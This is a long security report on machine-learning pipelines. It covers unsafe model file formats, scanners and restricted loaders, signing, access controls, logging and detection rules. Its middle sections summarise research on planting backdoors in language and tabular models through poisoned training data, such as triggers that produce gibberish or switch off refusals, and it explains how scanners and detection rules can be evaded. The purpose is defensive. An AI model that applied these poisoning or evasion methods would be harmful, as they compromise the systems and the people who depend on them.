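Digregorio and colleagues examined how five frameworks save and load models: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They also compared five sites for sharing models: Hugging Face, Kaggle, and the hubs for TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. Only Hugging Face documented that it scanned uploaded models.

The researchers then looked for flaws in Keras's "safe mode" and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both are advertised as safe ways to load a complete model. They found six flaws, each of which let a model file run code. Keras and Skops describe the model in JSON instead of pickle, but the JSON could name Python functions for the loading program to call, so it had much the same weakness as pickle.

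Keras barely checked those names, so an attacker could pass off an ordinary system function as a layer of the model. Version 3.9 restricted the names to trusted software, mainly Keras itself. The researchers got around this by calling a function inside Keras that turned safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a file used an older format.

In Skops, an attacker could show the user one name to approve while the program used another. A Skops function for documenting models also switched to an unsafe loader if the file was not a valid Skops archive. Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 are the first versions with all the fixes. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode a reliable security boundary, because "models are code".

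The researchers uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its four scanners supported the format. Harmless Keras models with a custom layer were labelled "Unsafe".

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running two short Keras programs that differed only in whether safe mode was on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of participants worried about the model running code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's restricted loading had a smaller effect, raising average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0.

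The sample is small and came partly from social media, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But the same people answered both questions, and their answers changed a lot. A data scientist who trusts the word "safe" may see no reason to open a downloaded model on an isolated machine.

### Restricting what a model file may do

A restricted loader reads pickle files but calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has included one since 2022 and used it by default since version 2.6. Its standard list is short. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their models will load.

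PickleBall analyses each library's source code to list the functions a genuine model needs, then blocks all others during loading. If a file mentions an unlisted function, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it. Leftover training records that the model never uses therefore don't prevent the model from loading.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. It blocked every malicious file and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. PyTorch's loader also blocked every malicious file but loaded only 62.3% of the harmless ones.

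PickleBall's average combines very different results for different libraries. It loaded every test model from 11 of the 16 libraries, while 44 of its 51 failures came from two versions of YOLO, an image recognition program. Depending on which libraries it uses, a company might therefore see no loading failures or find that most of its models no longer load.

The insurer would have an easier task than a user of public models because it knows which library its training job used. It can test the approved list on its own files and add anything missing. An intruder who then replaced a file would have to cause harm using only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues accept that this might be possible, though they knew of no such attack. Their design does not try to detect altered weights.

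### How often scanners miss malicious files

A scanner inspects a model file and reports anything suspicious, usually before a program loads it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 1,051 pickle files, of which 92 were malicious.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
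| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not process. This makes PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, look more effective than it is. In a preliminary test, PickleScan failed to scan any of seven malicious files packaged in an unusual way. A company that lets unscanned files through would have accepted all seven.

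False alarms matter too, because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. If the insurer saved 1,000 harmless pickle models a year, at these rates PickleScan would flag about 287 of them, DITTO about seven, and Fickling nearly all. Fickling's warnings would therefore hardly help the insurer distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

The older scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it uses. DITTO traces how the file would use each function, without running it, then uses a language model to check whether the result looks malicious. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Qin and colleagues also assembled the test files, including two examples of an attack they had discovered, so an independent test might be less favourable.

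Another approach is to watch what happens when the model runs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, ModelShield, tested on PickleBall's files. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, or 44%. Kellas and colleagues had found that an earlier tool missed 40. Qin and colleagues ran one of the 84 files in isolation and concluded that it is probably harmless, but removing it would barely change these rates.

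On this evidence, restricted loaders protect better than most scanners against files that run code. They can block an unfamiliar function without determining whether its use is malicious.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

An intruder who can write to the data lake can try to change the model before anyone saves it. One aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

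In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data an attack requires. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

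The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

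Gibberish is an easy effect to measure, but a crude one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

Later experiments suggest that 250 is not a general threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights through the later stages of training. When poison made up 0.01% or less of the data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training, though each setting was run only once. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to teach an AI agent a hidden action by fine-tuning. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues'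 study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding clean data to poisoned data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

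They attribute this to the name and the task always appearing together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot separate their effects. Training tends to link German with writing number lists, a task that does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause of the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

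L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. Some minimum amount of poison is still necessary, because with 50 poisoned examples L could not rise above about 0.03 however much clean data the training set contained. These results resemble those of the experiment, but the researchers present the formula as a simplified hypothesis and did not independently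 measure its constants.

The effect also appeared in image classification. The team trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled as 7. The patch then made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The patch almost always worked on digits from 0 to 4 even without the clean data, so the clean data was needed only to spread the backdoor to digits the team had not poisoned.

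Clarke and colleagues tested two fairly small language models and this classifier, using their own poison. Clean data on unrelated tasks usually had little or no effect. But an intruder in a data lake would not have to supply matching clean data, because the lake already holds the company's genuine records. If the insurer trained a test model on a suspicious batch of records alone, a harmless result would not prove that the batch was safe to use with the rest.

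### Changing records in a claims table

The language model experiments are a poor guide to how many records an attacker would need to change in the insurer's lake. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were each about as long as a magazine article, whereas a claim is one row in a table. If the fraud model's training table had 200,000 rows, changing 250 of them would alter 0.125% of the data, and none of these studies shows that this would be enough.

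*CatBack* (2025) is closer to the insurer's case because it tests backdoors on tables, including with XGBoost. On one dataset with 1% of the rows poisoned, an XGBoost model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 98% of rows with the trigger. It classified about 85% of ordinary rows correctly, roughly the same as with 10% poisoned. On the insurer's table, 1% would be 2,000 rows, eight times as many as 250. The attack might work with fewer, but these results are not available for rates below 1%.

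The number matters most when the attacker has limited access. A dishonest claims handler might be able to alter a few dozen records before somebody noticed. An intruder using a service identity that can write to the whole table could change 2,000 rows almost as easily as 20. The fraud ring would also have to include the trigger in its own claims, perhaps as an unusual combination of repair shop and type of damage, but it controls what those claims contain.

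The insurer would probably test each new model on past claims before using it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments with simple classifiers on two sets of small images. Mislabeling training examples visibly reduced accuracy, but backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and never reduced accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points. Testing for accuracy may therefore catch an intruder who damages the data at random but miss one who wants particular claims to pass.

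Frequent retraining can help both attackers and defenders. Each run gives an intruder with write access another chance, and poisoned rows keep affecting new models until they are removed from the table. But removing them can undo the damage. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), adding poisoned rows to a clean decision-tree model made the backdoor work every time, and removing the influence of those rows returned its success rate to the clean model's level. To do this, the insurer would need to know which rows had changed, either from earlier versions of the table or from a reliable record of edits.

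Changed data can affect some newer models without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, in tests that used 2,000 rows. These models read a set of labelled rows whenever they make predictions, so an intruder who could alter those rows on a live system could affect its next prediction.

Training settings also change how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) searched for settings that made neural networks harder to poison, and increased the required share of poisoned data by three to five times with little loss of accuracy. Companies already search for settings that improve accuracy, so this would be easier to adopt than defences that require rebuilding the training process, which managed cloud services often don't allow.

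Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that the attacker controlled some data but not the training environment. An intruder on an MLOps platform might also be able to change the training settings. When they wrote in 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a production model, so the evidence that these attacks can work is much stronger than the evidence that criminals use them.

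### What a model signature proves

Signing protects a model's stored fingerprint from an intruder who could otherwise replace it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software calculates a fingerprint for every file in the model's folder, lists the fingerprints in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the company recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature. An intruder who alters a file can calculate a new fingerprint but cannot sign the new manifest as the company, so the company can safely store the signature beside the model.

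OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, supports signing for models of any format and size. A company can manage its own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore gives the signer a short-lived certificate after they log in, then records the signature in a public log. An intruder therefore has no long-lived key to steal. The company must specify whose signature it expects, or an intruder could sign an altered model under their own name.

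A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since a particular person or service signed them, so the model could already have been unsound when it was signed. If the insurer's training job signs each model automatically, an intruder who can run code as that job can submit an altered model and receive a genuine signature. Short-lived certificates would not help, because the intruder could request a new one. In October 2026, an attacker similarly made LiteLLM's own release system publish a malicious version.

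Signing also fails to detect poisoned training data. If an intruder changes the claims table before a training run, the insurer will sign the resulting model in good faith, and every later signature check will succeed. OpenSSF plans to let signatures include information about the sources of training data. This could help an investigator find every model trained on a particular table, but signing the table's name would not prove that its rows were accurate.

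*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when a company signs the weights but not the templates and other files that control how an application uses the model. At the insurer, one of those files might set the fraud score above which a claim goes to an investigator. An intruder who raised that threshold could get false claims paid without changing the model. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack, but it does not stop an intruder from moving the production label to an older, less accurate version, because that version's signature is still valid.

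Some large companies now sign the models they publish. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up signature checks themselves on the machines that download and serve models. If the insurer signed its fraud model but its serving endpoint never checked the signature, the endpoint would load an intruder's replacement without warning.

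## What to harden, and how well the evidence supports each measure

Government agencies recommend signing models, along with most of the other measures in this section. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, lists ten practices for protecting the data that AI systems use. An earlier guide from much the same agencies, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), covers the systems themselves. It is for organisations that run AI developed by somebody else, so a company that trains its own models has to adapt it.

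Neither guide gives figures for how much its practices reduce risk. Agencies from eight countries later issued joint guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which leaves each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. That is sensible, because a hospital and a games company have different things to lose, but it gives little help to a company with time for only two or three measures this year. To choose them, the company has to look at what stopped or would have stopped actual attacks.

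The measures below follow the order in which an intruder would usually meet them.

### Closing public access and requiring a login

Intruders can't exploit a server's flaws, default password or missing login if they can't reach the server. After investigating intrusions into LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, Microsoft (2026) advised companies to keep the management pages of AI gateways off the internet and to require a login for the web pages and APIs. Hawkins recommends that notebooks and artefact stores accept connections only from an approved list of IP addresses. For Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson pass on advice to turn off machines' external IP addresses and set up a perimeter around the project's cloud services.

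The evidence for closing public access is about the strongest in this field because it comes from real intrusions. Closing access would have stopped both campaigns against Ray and probably the three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. It would also have kept outsiders from reaching MLflow's flaws before anyone had found them.

Data scientists have to connect to the company's network before they open a notebook, and outside collaborators need accounts, but these are small inconveniences. A closed network doesn't stop an intruder who is already on an employee's laptop, so the servers inside it need logins too. The company should test those logins by trying to use each server's functions without logging in, because MLflow's login left some functions open.

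### Patching and deleting old machines

Patching removes a known flaw, but attackers may exploit it before the patch is applied. They were trying to exploit MLflow's webhook flaw within hours of its CVE being published. Patching therefore works best as a second defence behind a closed network, and matters most for servers that have to stay reachable.

An upgrade can also change how a library behaves. The NSA advises a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an organisation redeploys an updated model, and a major library upgrade may need similar tests. Data scientists on a deadline will want to postpone that work.

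A company can reduce the number of machines it has to patch by shutting notebook machines down on a schedule and deleting those that nobody needs, as Hawkins suggests. He also suggests limiting how long notebook code can run, which would cut off an intruder's remote session but could also stop an overnight training run. Both suggestions make sense, but they rest on his judgement as an attacker, not measurement. Shutting down idle machines is easier to justify because it also saves money.

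### Protecting data scientists' accounts

Hawkins would treat data scientists like database administrators. Each would have a separate account for machine learning systems. The company would keep that account's credentials in a system that controls and records their use, and would monitor the data scientists' workstations more closely. The NSA recommends dedicated workstations for administrative work and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.

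A physical security key is one form of phishing-resistant authentication. It responds only to the genuine website, so an employee who falls for a fake sign-in page gives the attacker nothing usable. It does not stop device code phishing, so the company has to turn off device code sign-in separately.

The case for a second factor is strong, because none of the Snowflake accounts that the attackers entered had one. The case for separate accounts is weaker. They help when an attacker steals a data scientist's everyday password, but in two of IBM's scenarios the testers took over the workstation and could have stolen the credentials of any account used there. A dedicated workstation would help more in those scenarios, but few data scientists want to carry two laptops. A company could reserve the second machine for the few people who can change production models.

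Access keys should also expire, and Hawkins and Thompson recommend frequently replacing those that don't, such as BigML's.

### Removing stored passwords

A secrets manager keeps passwords out of notebooks, shared drives and code repositories, where anyone who can read a file can copy them. Microsoft similarly recommends keeping an AI gateway's provider keys in a managed store instead of in environment variables. It also recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. A thief who steals a virtual key can spend only up to its limit, and the company can cancel that key without interrupting other teams.

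This is one of the easier measures to adopt, since data scientists only need to add a few lines of code and remember to use them. The evidence for it is also good. IBM's testers found a plain-text password in a notebook during client work, and the LiteLLM intruder collected secrets from environment variables.

A secrets manager offers less protection against an attacker who controls the machine and can request the password or, as happened on Wiz's decoys, read a key from memory.

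### Narrowing service identities

Narrower permissions limit the loss however the intruder got in. Hawkins and Thompson advise limiting each Vertex AI service account to a specific pipeline. A company has to know which data is sensitive before it can decide what each identity should be able to read, and NSA recommends classifying data by sensitivity. An AI system's output should generally get the same classification as its input, so the insurer would protect its fraud scores as carefully as the claims they come from.

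A project may not need all the data it can read. NSA also recommends masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic false ones. The fraud model probably doesn't need claimants' real names, and a thief would get less from a table without them. But masking can remove useful information. Five claimants sharing one address may be a sign of fraud, so masking has to replace a given address with the same false value every time it appears.

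Of the measures on this list, narrow permissions are probably the biggest nuisance for data scientists. A job fails because it needs one more table, and somebody has to wait for an administrator to grant access. If the wait is usually three days, administrators will come under pressure to grant access to everything, which may be how the insurer's notebook got access to 10 TB. A company that wants narrow permissions to last should handle requests for a single folder quickly.

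Researchers have shown many times, on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, that an identity with broad permissions lets an attacker turn limited access into much wider access. Narrowing permissions therefore almost certainly reduces losses, but nobody seems to have compared losses at companies with broad and narrow permissions, so the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement.

### Restricting outbound traffic and the metadata service

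Most programs on an MLOps platform need to contact only a few outside services. Microsoft advises blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. It would also block connections to bare IP addresses and unusual ports, both of which the LiteLLM intruder used.

An alarm for large uploads might have missed that intruder, who sent the stolen database records out in small pieces. An intruder can also hide information in the domain names a machine looks up, and those lookups may be allowed when other traffic is blocked. Microsoft therefore recommends filtering and recording them too.

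The approved list does not stop every attack. Attackers on Ray clusters fetched their instructions from GitLab and GitHub, which many training machines need to contact. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured put the data it collected into the gateway's normal reply, so it needed no new outgoing connection.

Data scientists often install packages and download public models, so they will notice this measure immediately. The company can keep an internal copy of approved packages and hold back new releases there for a few days, but somebody has to maintain it. Microsoft bases its advice on what intruders did, and describes no case in which an approved list kept a company's data from leaving.

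Rules about internet traffic don't cover the metadata service, which is inside the cloud. A company can block the service on machines whose programs need no cloud credentials, but usually not on a notebook or training machine, because the project's own code gets its credentials from it. On AWS, the company can require a stricter version of the service, though this may break old software that supports only the original. The stricter version stops only some attacks, so limiting the permissions of the machine's service identity is the better protection where the machine must keep its access.

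### What a speed limit protects

A company can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves. A 140-gigabyte language model takes about 19 minutes to copy out at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large language model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The insurer's training tables | 0.8 TB | 1.8 hours | 7.4 days |
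| The insurer's fraud model | 200 MB | Under 2 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| 100,000 customer records of 2 kilobytes each | 200 MB | Under 2 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

The slower speed could allow a security team to interrupt a theft of the language model rather than discover it afterwards. A team that reviews its alerts once a day would have a chance to act within 31 hours, but almost none within 19 minutes. The limit would not help protect the fraud model, because even at 10 Mbit/s a thief could copy it before anybody could read an alert. The same is true of selected customer records, and a thief who knows which data is valuable does not need to take all 10 TB.

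Even for large models, the limit works only if it applies to all the company's machines together. An intruder who controls ten machines with separate limits can send a tenth of the model from each and finish in about three hours. The data also has to pass through the limited connection. If the artefact store accepts requests from anywhere, an intruder can take credentials from the notebook and download the model straight from the cloud provider at full speed, so the company has to restrict the store to its own network first.

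A strict limit would also slow data scientists who send large files to partners or other clouds. The company could exempt approved transfers, but each exemption gives an intruder another possible route. The case for speed limits rests on this arithmetic, since none of the intrusions described earlier is known to have encountered one.

### Separating read access from write access

Most components need only one kind of access to any given location. Notebooks can read the training tables while a separate data-preparation job writes them. Endpoints can lose write access to the artefact store without disrupting data scientists' work.

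Notebooks are harder to restrict because people use them to try things out and save the results. The company can give each team a separate folder for experiments and let only the training job save models for production. For model weights, the NSA also recommends two-person control, under which no employee can get access alone. The company should use this only for production, because it is practical for a fraud model that goes into production once a month but impractical for a team that trains 50 test models a day.

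For datasets, NSA recommends an append-only record in which whoever changes the data signs the change. If an intruder altered 2,000 rows of the claims table, the insurer could use this record to find and remove those rows before retraining. The record takes up storage and slows corrections, and NSA accepts that organisations may sometimes need to delete old material.

There is little evidence that criminals alter companies' models or training data. NCSC-NZ states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it does not name any organisation they harmed. Restrictions that cost little are still worth having. A company that does not yet require a second login factor should do so before building a signed record of every change to its data.

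### Signing and checking models

A signature lets the endpoint reject a file that somebody replaced after training. NSA recommends keeping the models' fingerprints in a secure vault, and NCSC-NZ adds that the company should keep a registry of versions it has verified, tested and approved.

NCSC-NZ recommends file formats that hold only weights or can't run code, which "rarely have significant downsides". That is probably right for a new model, but less true for a company with hundreds of old pickle files, which data scientists would have to convert and retest. The experiments by Kellas and colleagues give good evidence for using restricted loaders as a temporary measure.

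The advice on scanners is more cautious. NSA recommends approved scanners "if and when available", and NCSC-NZ says the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. Tests by Qin and colleagues support this.

Signatures don't reveal poisoned training data, so each model version still needs testing against reference data. NCSC-NZ notes that this comparison is useless if an intruder has changed the reference data too, so the insurer should keep its test claims somewhere the notebook can't write to. It should also keep the previous approved version ready to restore, because NSA recommends being able to return quickly to the last known good version.

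### Logs to switch on first

To find out who copied a model, a company needs a log of every read from its artefact store. The large cloud providers generally don't keep one by default.

| Platform | What to switch on first | Default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | File reads and writes in the storage that holds models and training data | Off |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs for storage and Vertex AI | Off, except for some BigQuery services |
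| Azure | Read and write logs for the storage account, then the workspace's logs of model and datastore use | Not stored until the customer sets it up |
| MLflow | The server's access log, with copies sent to a central system | Needs extra settings when the server starts |

AWS's *Logging data events* says these records cost extra and are often numerous. If the insurer's 7 TB of claims documents consisted of 1-megabyte files, a job that read them all would produce about seven million entries. Customers can choose which storage and actions to record, and AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends recording file access wherever the data is sensitive or critical to the business. The insurer could start with the artefact store and the training tables, then add the customer records.

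On Google Cloud, the customer has to turn on the logs, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. On Azure, the customer has to create a setting that sends the logs to a destination, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. An answer on Microsoft's support site adds that this has to be done for each resource and each category of log. If an administrator turns on logging for writes but not for reads, the logs will show tampering but not theft.

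Logging doesn't burden data scientists, apart from some loss of privacy. It doesn't stop an intruder, but without it a company can't reconstruct which files were accessed. NSA recommends keeping logs in backups that nobody can change, since an intruder with enough permissions might otherwise delete them.

### IBM's detection rules and false alarms

With those logs in place, a company can use the detection rules that Hawkins published with his attacks. His SageMaker rules for model theft and tampering match when one identity at one network address lists the models and then copies or replaces a file within 24 hours. These rules cannot work without the file-access logs. Another rule matches when somebody stops a notebook machine, attaches a new start-up script and restarts it.

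Hawkins's Azure rule for tampering combines storage logs with records of model and datastore use, matching them by subscription and resource group, so in a busy workspace it might combine the ordinary work of two colleagues. He lists rules for dataset theft and poisoning in Azure but not in SageMaker, so an intruder who copied only the claims tables from an AWS data lake would not trigger any of his SageMaker rules. For MLflow, he offers searches of the server's log, including one for the name of IBM's own test tool, but a real attacker could change that name or use a different tool.

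Hawkins shows his Azure and SageMaker rules detecting attacks he carried out himself. He gives no false-alarm rate, and he says in his conference slides that he is not a detection engineer.

False alarms are likely to be the main problem, because analysts will stop reading alerts when almost all of them are false. Suppose a company has 200 data scientists, and on a normal day 40 of them look up an existing model and download it to compare with a new one. The theft rule raises 40 alerts, which take ten hours to check at 15 minutes each. Over 250 working days, that adds up to 10,000 alerts. If one intruder steals a model that year, about one alert in 10,000 is real.

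An intruder who knows the rule can also avoid it by listing the models on Monday and copying one on Wednesday, or by changing network address between steps.

The company can reduce the number of alerts by also requiring something unusual for the person, such as an unfamiliar address. If only two of the 40 data scientists work from an unfamiliar address on a normal day, the alert fires twice. It would catch a thief who uses a phished token from elsewhere but miss one working inside the data scientist's own notebook.

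Tampering is easier to distinguish from normal work. If every training run saves its model under a new name, nobody has a good reason to overwrite a file already in the registry. Overwrite alerts should then be rare and worth investigating immediately. Data scientists would have to stop saving over old files.

Machines with a narrow job are also easier to monitor than people. An AI gateway rarely needs to open a command shell, so Microsoft suggests searching for gateways that do. It has more confidence in a match when the gateway also reads secrets and contacts an unfamiliar server. The same search is much less useful for notebooks, which routinely run arbitrary code. Microsoft researchers similarly note that behaviour that would be a warning sign elsewhere has come to seem normal for AI software on the company's Kubernetes service.

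### Replacing credentials after a breach

After a break-in, the company should assume that the intruder copied every credential on the machine. Microsoft advises replacing all credentials associated with a compromised gateway. For LiteLLM, these include the providers' keys, the virtual keys, the administrator key and the database password.

The company should first cut the intruder off, then rebuild the machine from a clean copy, and only then enter new credentials, because the altered RAGFlow server would have sent any new key to the intruder. NSA recommends having a way to quickly block a suspected user, or to disconnect everyone from the AI systems in a major incident. Temporary cloud credentials may keep working until they expire, so the company should also restrict the service identity's permissions in the meantime.

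The company then has to check that the old credentials no longer work. LiteLLM's developers listed a leaked key for revocation but forgot to revoke it, and an attacker used it months later. This is strong evidence for the check. New credentials also don't repair a poisoned table or a replaced model, so the company has to compare both with copies from before the break-in.

Replacing every key can cause a day or more of failed jobs for data scientists. The disruption is shorter if the company already knows which programs use each key, and companies that limited what each identity could access beforehand have fewer keys to replace.

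### The insurer after three changes

Suppose the insurer starts from a worse position than before. The notebook's service identity can read and write all 10 TB of the data lake, and the notebook still contains the tracking server's password in plain text. The insurer then makes three changes, and an intruder who controls the notebook tries again after each one.

| Change | What the intruder can still copy | What the intruder can still alter with the notebook's identity |
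|---|---|---|
| None | All 10 TB, and other teams' models through the tracking server | Everything in the lake |
| Limit the notebook's identity to the fraud project | The project's 1 TB, and other teams' models | The training tables and the fraud model |
| Move the password to a secrets manager and limit the login to the fraud team's models | The project's 1 TB | The training tables and the fraud model |
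| Make the notebook's identity and its tracking-server login read-only for production data and models | The project's 1 TB | Nothing in production |

Limiting the identity puts nine-tenths of the data out of the intruder's reach but doesn't protect the fraud model. The narrower login protects the pricing and cancellation models; moving the password alone wouldn't help much. Read-only access stops the intruder from replacing the fraud model or altering past claims directly, but the data scientists then need a separate folder and tracking server for their experiments.

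The intruder may still be able to change the model indirectly. If the data scientist's login lets the intruder edit the training code, the training job will run the altered code with its own write access and sign the result. To prevent this, the insurer has to require a second employee to approve each change to the code before the job runs it.

That leaves the 1 TB that the project needs. If access to the lake is restricted to the company's network and outgoing traffic is limited to 10 Mbit/s, copying that 1 TB would take more than nine days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. An attacker could still copy the fraud model in under three minutes.
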